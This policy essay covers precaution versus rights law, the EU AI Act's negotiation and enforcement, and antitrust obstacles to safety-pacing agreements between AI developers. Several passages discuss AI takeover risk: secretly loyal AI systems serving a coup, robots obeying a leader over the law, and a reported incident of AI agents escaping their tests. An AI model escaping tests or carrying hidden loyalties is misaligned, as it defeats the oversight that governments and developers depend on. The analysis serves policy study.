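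In the United States, liability for AI still comes mostly from state law on negligence and defective products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, and accepted at that early stage that the app could count as a product. Cases like hers may make companies more careful with the public, but we can learn little from them about harm on the scale Weil has in mind.

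### Rights law also prevents harm

Rights lawyers can fairly object that this debate portrays their work as only repairing harm afterwards, when rights law also prevents it. A warrant requirement means a judge must approve a search before it happens. An injunction stops a programme that is still running. The SyRI ruling faulted the government for having no independent review before each project and for not assessing the privacy risks of each one in advance. The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI outright.

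Courts have even protected rights against harm that lies decades ahead. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down part of the country's climate law because it left so much of the work of cutting emissions until after 2030 that it threatened the future freedom of the young people who had sued. The court said the state must also protect future generations, but people not yet born have no individual rights to enforce. The case succeeded because some of the people who would bear the burden were already alive and could sue. It also relied on decades of climate science, and no comparable science exists for AI takeover.

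The rights groups also object that prevention relies on forecasts, which can do harm. SyRI was a preventive system that predicted who was likely to commit fraud, and people in poor districts came under suspicion before they had done anything wrong. A government that believed a coup was coming could use the same reasoning to justify watching engineers, opposition politicians or anyone who rented a lot of computing power.

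Catastrophic-risk thinkers have a reply to this from economics. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 that when a decision cannot be reversed and more information is on the way, waiting has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. Suppose a ministry wants to hand part of its command system to AI, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the AI has a serious hidden flaw. Another year of tests would find half of such flaws, but the delay would cost $3 billion. If the ministry could discover the flaw later and repair the damage for $20 billion, the tests would save $0.1 billion on average, so they would not be worth the delay. If the flaw led to a permanent loss worth $1 trillion, the tests would save $5 billion on average, and the ministry should run them.

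This argument supports delay only while there is something to learn. If the tests found only one flaw in five, they would save $2 billion on average and would no longer be worth the wait. Delay can also have irreversible effects, for example if an autocracy used the time to build a lead that democracies could never close. The numbers also have the weakness AlgorithmWatch criticizes, since nobody has observed how often such flaws occur.

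The argument also leaves open who should bear the losses from a mistaken precaution. A developer that has to delay a safe model for three months loses money, while a person whom the police wrongly detain loses liberty and may also lose a job and a home. A rule that allows action on weak evidence is therefore much easier to defend if it restricts powerful institutions rather than individuals. Most of the coup safeguards that Davidson and colleagues recommend restrict developers, ministries and armies, so they are easier to defend on this ground than screening the public for people who might misuse AI.

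### Rules that serve both aims

Shavell concluded that regulation and liability usually work best together. A regulator knows less than a firm about that firm's risks, so a single standard will be too strict for some firms and too lax for others. Liability gives the riskier firms a reason to do more than the minimum. If firms' assets are very small compared with the harm, or lawsuits are unlikely, liability adds nothing and the law must rely on regulation alone. Catastrophic AI risk is close to that extreme, unlike ordinary injuries from AI products. It would make sense to require safeguards against takeover in advance and leave companies fully liable for other harms.

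Before a government uses an important AI system on its own population, an independent body should have to approve it, with access to the model, the data and the evidence that the system works. The Hague court wanted roughly this in order to protect privacy and prevent discrimination. With some different expertise, the same reviewers could check whether a military or police system would obey one official over the law. They would need the power to refuse approval. The committee that advised on SyRI projects lacked that power because its advice was not binding, and its members came from bodies with an interest in fighting fraud.

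Organisations should also be able to challenge a secret programme without naming a victim, as they could in the Netherlands. Judges could then review surveillance without waiting for a leak. While the government still obeys the courts, judges could also examine systems that might later help someone hold on to power.

Agencies should keep records of what their AI systems did and who ordered it, with a copy that the agency cannot alter. Compensating victims is harder without such records, as the Dutch recovery operation shows. An auditor looking for illegal orders or a hidden loyalty would need the same records. They should cover officials and AI systems in detail but hold as little as possible about the public, so that they don't become another surveillance database.

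Finally, no government should adopt an AI system that it cannot stop using. To be able to stop, a government must keep trained staff and a second supplier, and set an expiry date on its legal authority to use the system. Use must end when the authority does, unlike the collection under Section 702, which continued after the statute lapsed.

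## What did each side win and lose in the EU AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, includes weaker versions of some of these safeguards. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed rules for "high-risk" ones, such as scoring job applicants or benefit claims, and leaves most others alone. It also regulates the most powerful AI models, whatever people use them for.

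A coalition that included EDRi, Access Now and Amnesty International campaigned for the Act to ban biometric surveillance and limit how police and border authorities use AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, campaigned for duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Both sides published what they wanted, so their demands can be checked against the law.

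### From the proposal to the deal

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) lists the four kinds of AI the proposal would have banned: subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, some social scoring, and some police use of live remote biometric identification in public places. Remote biometric identification means recognising people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. A live system compares passers-by with a watchlist, while a retrospective one searches recordings.

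The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Slovenia, which chaired the member states' talks in late 2021, introduced an article on them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). ChatGPT's release a year later made this technical addition one of the main disputes.

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. In a statement that EUbusiness republished, EDRi called it "in many ways a win for fundamental rights". Parliament wanted to ban all live and most retrospective biometric identification in public, along with predictive policing and emotion recognition in key sectors. It also wanted to impose duties on developers of foundation models, the large models that other companies use to build products.

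FLI thought these duties were too narrow. *AI Act Trilogue* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) set out its demands for the closed-door talks between Parliament, the Commission and the member states. FLI wanted an outside body to assess every general-purpose system, as the drafts already envisaged for face recognition, because it did not trust companies to police themselves. Developers would have to check who their customers were and how they used the system, and could no longer avoid the rules by declaring that nobody should use the system for high-risk purposes. A new EU agency, the AI Office, would coordinate enforcement.

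In November the governments of France, Germany and Italy tried to remove the binding duties. They backed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report on their joint paper. Their plan would have imposed no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). The French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had pressed for lighter rules.

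France, Germany and Italy had a lot of leverage. Member states can block a law only if at least four of them, with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population, oppose it. These three had about 47 per cent, so they needed one more country. But their paper provoked a public backlash, and AI experts warned the German government that a law without foundation models would be a "historic failure".

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after three days of talks. They settled the rules for general-purpose models first and the rules for police last. Police biometrics had been one of the largest stumbling blocks, according to Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*. Parliament gave up its demand for a full ban but kept binding duties for general-purpose models. The three governments got a code of practice that developers could use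 to show compliance.

### What the police may still do

Article 5 of the final Act contained eight bans, twice as many as the proposal. The additions include bans on building face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, reading emotions at work or school, and using only a profile or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime.

The ban on live biometric identification by police in public places has three exceptions. Police may use it where strictly necessary to:

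- search for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- find a person suspected of one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

A country must first pass a law that allows such searches. The police must assess the effects on fundamental rights, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they have to stop and delete the results.

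WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) points out that the ban covers police use of live systems but not their sale. Companies can therefore keep selling them. Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a scorecard written with EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and others, objects that companies can even export systems whose use the EU bans.

For the coalition, the final Act is better than the 2021 proposal but clearly worse than Parliament's position. The final exception is narrower than the one in the proposal, which let police search for suspects in 32 categories of crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years. EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* says that the Act takes a step towards legalising a practice that no EU country had explicitly allowed. That is a reasonable fear, but a government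 that passes no law of its own gets no new power from the Act.

The rules for retrospective searches are much looser. Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’* reports a complaint by Svenja Hahn, a liberal member of the European Parliament, that the text changed after the December deal to let police search recordings without a court's approval. The adopted text requires approval beforehand or within 48 hours, except for a first attempt to identify a suspect from evidence linked to a crime. If someone breaks a window during a march, the police could search recordings of the march for that person without asking a judge. Amnesty and its partners think this standard is lower than the one in existing data protection law.

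Border authorities got the widest exceptions. They and the police may use emotion recognition, which the Act bans at work and school. They register their high-risk systems in a section of the EU database that the public can't see. Amnesty International notes that the high-risk list leaves out software that forecasts migration in order to stop it, and that AI in the EU's large migration databases doesn't have to comply with the Act until 2030.

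### The national-security exclusion

The coalition's most serious defeat is Article 2(3), which exempts from the Act AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even if a private company runs them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). Verfassungsblog, a German site on constitutional law, traces the wording to the final stages of the talks.

If a police force and a domestic intelligence service bought the same face-recognition software, the police would need a national law and, usually, a judge's approval to use it live on a crowd. The AI Act would require neither for the intelligence service if it acted only for national security. The coalition argues that a government could use this exemption to set up biometric mass surveillance.

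Other law still limits what governments can do under the AI Act's national security exclusion. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments do not escape EU law merely by citing national security when they order telecoms companies to hand over data. A future ruling could narrow the AI Act's exclusion in the same way, and Verfassungsblog adds that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security. But someone would first have to find out about a secret system and bring a case.

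The exclusion matters as much to anyone worried about a coup. Robots that put a head of state's orders above the law would be military AI, so the Act would not require anyone to check whose orders they follow. The Act also would not have settled a European version of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

### Duties for the most powerful models

Articles 51 to 55 regulate models separately from the products that companies build with them:

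- **Article 51** defines a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" as one with high-impact capabilities. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate other models.
- **Article 52** gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets that condition or it learns that the model will. The developer can argue that the model is an exception.
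- **Article 53** requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them, inform companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties, unless they carry systemic risk.
- **Article 54** requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.
- **Article 55** adds duties for models with systemic risk. Developers must test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

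A cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about two weeks at the chip speed and usage that Davidson and colleagues assume. The threshold is easy to check but will become a poor measure of danger. If the computing needed for a given performance keeps falling by a factor of three each year, then three years after a model is trained at the threshold, a developer could match it with about 4 × 10²³ operations. To cover the newer model, the Commission would have to designate it or lower the threshold.

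FLI got binding duties but not its preferred way of enforcing them. Article 55 lets a developer test its own model, and the Act imposes no general duty to check customers. The AI Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. A developer that declares its model unsuitable for high-risk uses is not exempt from Articles 53 and 55, although it may not have to help customers with some paperwork.

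The Act may also miss the models that worry catastrophic-risk thinkers most. The European Commission says the Act does not cover research and development before a model's release. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Both statements could be true of a model that eventually goes on sale, but a chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal AI workforce might never sell the model that built it.

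### Complaints and explanations

Article 85 lets any person or organisation that suspects a breach complain to the national authority that supervises AI. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article does not guarantee an investigation or compensation. Amnesty and its partners say that public-interest groups have no right to complain. The wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority* suggests that they do, since it covers any "natural or legal person", which would include an association. Amnesty and its partners have better grounds for doubting whether the authorities can enforce the rules.

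Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover critical infrastructure, other laws can restrict it, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide it (European Commission, *Article 86*).

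A Dutch parent could have used this right, since the high-risk list includes systems that decide whether to reclaim benefits. It would have helped her contest the accusation sooner, but it would not have compensated her. The rights coalition also had allies with their own reasons to want redress. The consumer federation BEUC, for example, takes credit for the article in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026).

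### Demands and outcomes

The last column gives a judgement about the text, not about whether a campaign caused it.

| Demand | What the Act does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Rights coalition** | | |
| Ban live biometric identification in public | Bans police use, with three exceptions | Partly met |
| Ban retrospective identification | Allows it as a high-risk use | Mostly lost |
| Limit AI at borders | Gives authorities wide exceptions | Mostly lost |
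| Judge national-security exemptions case by case | Excludes national security as a whole | Lost |
| Require impact assessments | Requires them from public bodies and some companies, but not a duty to prevent the harms they list | Partly met |
| Give affected people remedies | Allows complaints and some explanations | Partly met |
| **FLI** | | |
| Put duties for general-purpose models in the law | Articles 51 to 55 | Met |
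| Require assessment by an outside body | Lets developers test their own models | Mostly lost |
| Make developers check customers | No general duty | Lost |
| Stop developers opting out | Applies the main duties whatever uses they rule out | Mostly met |
| Create an AI Office | Creates one inside the Commission | Mostly met |

Both sides got more from the Act than the 2021 proposal offered, so neither campaign clearly gained at the other's expense. The rights coalition's losses mostly concern what governments may do, while FLI's concern how closely anyone checks the developers.

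### The fight over the Code of Practice

The Act left much of the detail to a Code of Practice drafted by independent experts. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, but a draft of the Code from early 2025 made it optional for developers to consider several such harms. Meyer (2025), in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, reported that lawmakers who had shaped the Act feared the EU would weaken it under pressure from American technology companies and the Trump administration.

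The Code that the Commission published on 10 July 2025 has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter lists four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over whether those count as systemic.

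This is the clearest case in which catastrophic risks got more room than rights did. A list that a regulator can use now includes "loss of control", which is close to what this camp means by AI takeover, but not discrimination or mass surveillance. The lawmakers blamed companies and Washington, so it would be a mistake to infer that FLI or its allies pushed the rights risks out. More likely, though this is also an inference, developers resisted a long list and found it easier to accept risks that they already tested for.

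Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign still has to obey the Act. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories, while Meta refused and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Code cannot narrow the Act, so the Commission could still demand that a developer deal with a serious risk to fundamental rights.

### The 2026 delay

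In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The Council approved it on 29 June (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*), and it took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the duties for high-risk AI were due to begin. Those duties, which cover uses such as hiring, benefits, policing and migration, now start on 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, start in August 2028.

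The Commission argued for the delay on the grounds that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The delay mainly affected the rights coalition's gains. It postponed the impact assessments and the approval rule for retrospective face recognition. It also temporarily weakened Article 86, because organisations that do not yet have to keep the records the Act will require have less information with which to explain their decisions. The timetable for the duties on general-purpose models did not change.

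Rights groups also gained from the same law. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that people and organisations can complain to the authorities or enforce the ban in court. This gives them a stronger route to redress than Article 85 alone.

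### Enforcement so far

The original bans took effect in February 2025, and authorities could enforce them from that August. About a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The report describes a scattered system in which several authorities in one country may each enforce different bans. The lack of announced action could mean that companies and police are complying, or that nobody is checking.

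The Commission itself enforces the rules for general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaking an Article 5 ban is 7 per cent. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, these maximums are €600 million and €1.4 billion.

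The AI Office began requesting information within weeks of gaining the power to do so. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests covered security, outside testing and how developers monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

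After the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission also sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions on 6 November about AI agents that had escaped their tests, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She suggested that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. She said investigations were possible, but a request for information does not mean a company has broken the law.

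Virkkunen also said that developers of very capable models must use outside experts to test them. That is close to what FLI had asked for, but it goes further than the wording of Article 55. The Code does expect outside evaluation, with exceptions, so the Commission may recover part of what FLI lost in the negotiation through enforcement. But the Commission's capacity is limited. Its unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

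### Did the campaigns compete?

The two campaigns shared some opponents. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* covers an investigation that names France as the main force behind the exceptions for police and national security, with support from Italy, Hungary, Sweden and others. France and Italy had also signed the paper against binding rules for foundation models. So had Germany, though its governing coalition had promised in 2021 to support an EU ban on biometric recognition in public.

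The two sides' industry opponents also overlapped only in part. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* blames the security and surveillance industry, along with conservative lawmakers. Resistance to rules for foundation models came from the models' developers and from technology associations such as DOT Europe, whose *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* (2023) complained that the drafts had unclear definitions and scope.

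FLI also had help from people who reject its priorities. In 2023 researchers known for their work on present harms argued in the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* that general-purpose AI must not be exempt, and more than 50 people and institutions joined them. Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, which announced the brief, quotes the foundation's president, Mark Surman, warning against "being distracted by hype". Smaller technology companies had a commercial reason to oppose an exemption for model developers, since it would have left companies that built on those models responsible for any harm.

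This breadth makes it hard to credit any one group. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, lists the defeat of the exemption among its achievements in *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act*. ControlAI did draw attention to the issue, but so did the researchers, the smaller companies and the lawmakers who had voted for binding duties in June.

The rights coalition had fewer partners of this kind. Its April 2024 scorecard mentions general-purpose models only in connection with their developers' duty to document energy use, while FLI's paper concentrates on general-purpose systems. Neither campaign appears to have spent much effort on the other's main demand.

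Parliament may still have traded its demands on police biometrics for duties on general-purpose models. Its negotiators secured the duties first and then made concessions on biometrics, as one would expect if they were making a trade or if they had left the hardest subject until last. The talks took place behind closed doors, so the published texts cannot show which happened.

Who each rule would restrain explains the results better, though this is also an inference. The rights coalition asked governments to limit their own police, border guards and intelligence services, and those governments had to approve the law. FLI asked them to regulate companies, most of them American. France and Germany resisted such regulation most strongly when they had promising AI developers of their own. If this is right, the rights coalition would probably have lost on national security even if FLI had never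 campaigned.

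## Does antitrust enforcement get in the way of safety agreements between AI companies?

The AI Act places duties on each developer separately, so a developer that does more than the Act requires can still fall behind rivals that do the minimum. Some catastrophic-risk thinkers therefore want the leading companies to slow down together. Anti-monopoly advocates, who share AI Now's worry about the power of the largest technology firms, want more competition, and to them an agreement among market leaders to hold back better products looks like a cartel.

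### Why more rivals can mean less caution

*Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated in 2013, uses a small mathematical model to make the case for worrying about competition. Several companies race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a company down, so the company with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

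A company scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Here *e* is enmity, or how much the company minds losing. If *e* is 0, the company doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. In the simplest version, companies choose their safety levels before they know how skilled any of them are.

Suppose *n* companies have all chosen the same *s*, and one of them considers cutting its own safety by a small amount *d*. Its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning in place of a rival is worth *e* × *s*, so the cut gains it *e* × *s* × *d*/μ. But the company already wins one race in *n*, and its AI would then be more dangerous by *d*, which costs it *d*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

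s = μ / (n × e),

and companies choose full safety if that number is above 1. The table sets μ at 1.

| Number of companies | Chance of disaster if *e* = 0.5 | Chance of disaster if *e* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 60% | 20% |
| 8 | 75% | 50% |

Extra rivals make the race more dangerous because a company suffers from its own carelessness only when it wins, and it wins less often when it has more rivals. Halving how much companies mind losing to a rival helps as much as halving the number of companies. A government could therefore try to make losing less harmful, for example by guaranteeing the losers access to the best models, instead of reducing the number of competitors.

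Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows when companies know more about their own and one another's capabilities. A company that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to cut safety to catch up. Competition lawyers dislike rivals exchanging news of their progress too, so here safety and antitrust are both reasons to share less.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one race with one winner and omits regulators, lawsuits and customers who would leave a careless developer. There is also little real-world evidence. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause training for six months, and none did. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes this to the race, since no developer could be confident that the others would pause too. But some may have thought a pause pointless. Amodei (2026), in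 *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that it made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

### Why a single leader is not the answer

In the model's right-hand column, four companies are as careful as one. Cutting the number from four to one would therefore gain no safety, and it would remove three companies able to inspect the leader's systems or expose a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues treat exclusive access to the best AI as one of the main conditions for a coup. The model makes a strong safety case for monopoly only if companies hate losing. A sole developer has nobody to race against, but with *e* at 1, even two rivals face a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

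A monopolist might also be less careful than the model assumes. It could underestimate the danger, with no competitor's results to correct it, or race against a foreign state. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits a related problem with his own company's strategy. He argues that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

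An agreement between independent companies could slow the race and still leave several of them with comparable AI. A merger would combine them into one company, yet American law can be more lenient towards mergers than towards agreements. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that a company cannot conspire with its own subsidiary, so once the authorities let two developers merge, the new firm may legally set one pace for both. Strict enforcement against agreements, combined with lenient merger control, would push developers towards the concentration that worries both camps.

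Merger control in AI has so far dealt mainly with chips and cloud computing. Nvidia abandoned its $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022, after the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to block it. In September 2026, according to The Next Web, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The obvious competition concern is that a dominant chipmaker could favour models that run best on its own chips. Nvidia's promise is weaker protection against this than a condition that an authority can enforce.

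Monopoly cases can also affect who funds frontier developers. After a judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised internet search, the Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Google was a major investor in Anthropic, which objected, and the department dropped the demand in 2025. The judge barred Google from using exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini assistant. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that American, European and British authorities are now pursuing AI bundling, in which a company ties its AI to another product. These cases serve the anti-monopoly camp's aims and have little effect on safety agreements.

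### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American competition statute of 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as price-fixing and plain limits on output, are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without hearing any justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might treat it as illegal *per se*.

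Even under the rule of reason, a safety justification may fail. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association's ethics code forbade engineers to compete on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good, so the association could not defend its rule by arguing that competition was harmful.

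The ruling leaves room for some safety arguments. Companies that agree on a common test can say that it improves competition by helping customers compare products, but companies that agree to slow down have to argue that competition is dangerous, as the engineers did. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently, because most victims of a catastrophe would have had no part in any sale. But he expects a company's lawyers to worry about years of litigation and triple damages, however a court might eventually rule.

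The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures partial protection from antitrust law. Courts must judge these ventures under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government are liable only for actual damages rather than triple damages. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* considers this too little protection for a slowdown. The Act generally excludes agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, and restricting that research is the main purpose of a pause.

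Another exception protects lobbying. In cases from 1961 and 1965, the Supreme Court held that competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals. Developers can therefore campaign together for a compulsory slowdown, although antitrust law may still bar them from agreeing on one among themselves while they wait. The protection covers only genuine petitioning. In 1988 the Court refused to apply it to a steel-conduit maker that had helped pack a private standards meeting with voters to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code.

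European law has a broader prohibition and more explicit exceptions. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although the companies had not fixed prices. The case also shows why regulators distrust agreements between competitors to hold back, since these companies held back technology that would have protected the public.

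Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

- it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress
- consumers get a fair share of the benefit
- every restriction is indispensable to that benefit
- competition survives in a substantial part of the market.

A pause could plausibly meet the second condition if it prevented a catastrophe. The fourth is harder to meet, because a pause works best when every leading developer joins. Companies must also judge for themselves whether they qualify, and they face the consequences if they are wrong.

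### Which kinds of cooperation are risky?

In their 2021 article *AI & Antitrust*, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined how American and European competition law applies to proposals for cooperation between AI companies. One was OpenAI's promise in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-minded project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Hua and Belfield found tensions with the law but thought careful design could reduce many of them.

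Later work has concentrated on pauses. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause similar models until someone has investigated and reduced the danger. The legal risk depends on who makes the commitment and to whom. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also distinguishes exchanging technical warnings from discussing release dates, training investment or the pace of innovation.

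| Cooperation | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threats and test methods | Low | American agencies accepted similar sharing for cybersecurity in 2014 |
| Common safety standards | Low to moderate | Useful to buyers, but incumbents can write them to exclude rivals |
| Pausing alone under public pressure | Low | There is no agreement |
| Separate contracts with one auditor, who triggers pauses | Moderate to high | One company's failed test still holds back the others |
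| A formal agreement to delay models | High | It restricts what competitors may sell and when |
| Joint limits on output or training compute | Highest | It is closest to an ordinary cartel |

These ratings are rough, and no court has ruled on a safety pause between AI developers. A pause needs firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating to work, but a plaintiff would use these features to prove that an agreement existed. A vague understanding would be harder to prosecute, but companies could break it more easily.

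### The September call to slow down

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 made the dispute public. He argued that AI was speeding up its own development, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what badly aligned agents could do. He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, companies in democracies would coordinate on standards and limits, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of the second step were "legally challenging" and said the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

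*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the proposal within hours. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver to talk. Lehane and Amodei may not disagree, because companies take on little legal risk by talking about safety but a great deal by agreeing on limits.

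Officials responded coolly to calls for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at once, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He compared this to digging a moat to keep out new competitors. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, two former Biden administration officials, also saw no need for an exemption. Kanter said that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered to meet with any developer that had a specific concern.

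By 7 October, companies had asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, describes it as a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than a waiver for conversations. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse but also propose a structure for safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

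On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies almost entirely on public statements, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as evidence that he knew the legal risk. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

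The suit's obvious weakness is that Section 1 requires an agreement, and several executives can share the view that the industry should slow down without promising one another to do so. Calls for government action are also protected as lobbying. The companies' weeks of private work together are more open to challenge, though the risk depends on what they discussed. Even a weak suit can be expensive, which supports Felstead's point that legal uncertainty alone discourages cooperation.

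Antitrust is still only one of several obstacles to safety agreements. Developers could exchange warnings and test methods without an exemption, and each could slow down alone. Holland & Knight notes that OpenAI paused some training after the July attack. The law mainly obstructs binding joint limits, which the race model suggests matter most. Removing that obstacle would not by itself produce an agreement, because companies would still have to trust and verify one another.

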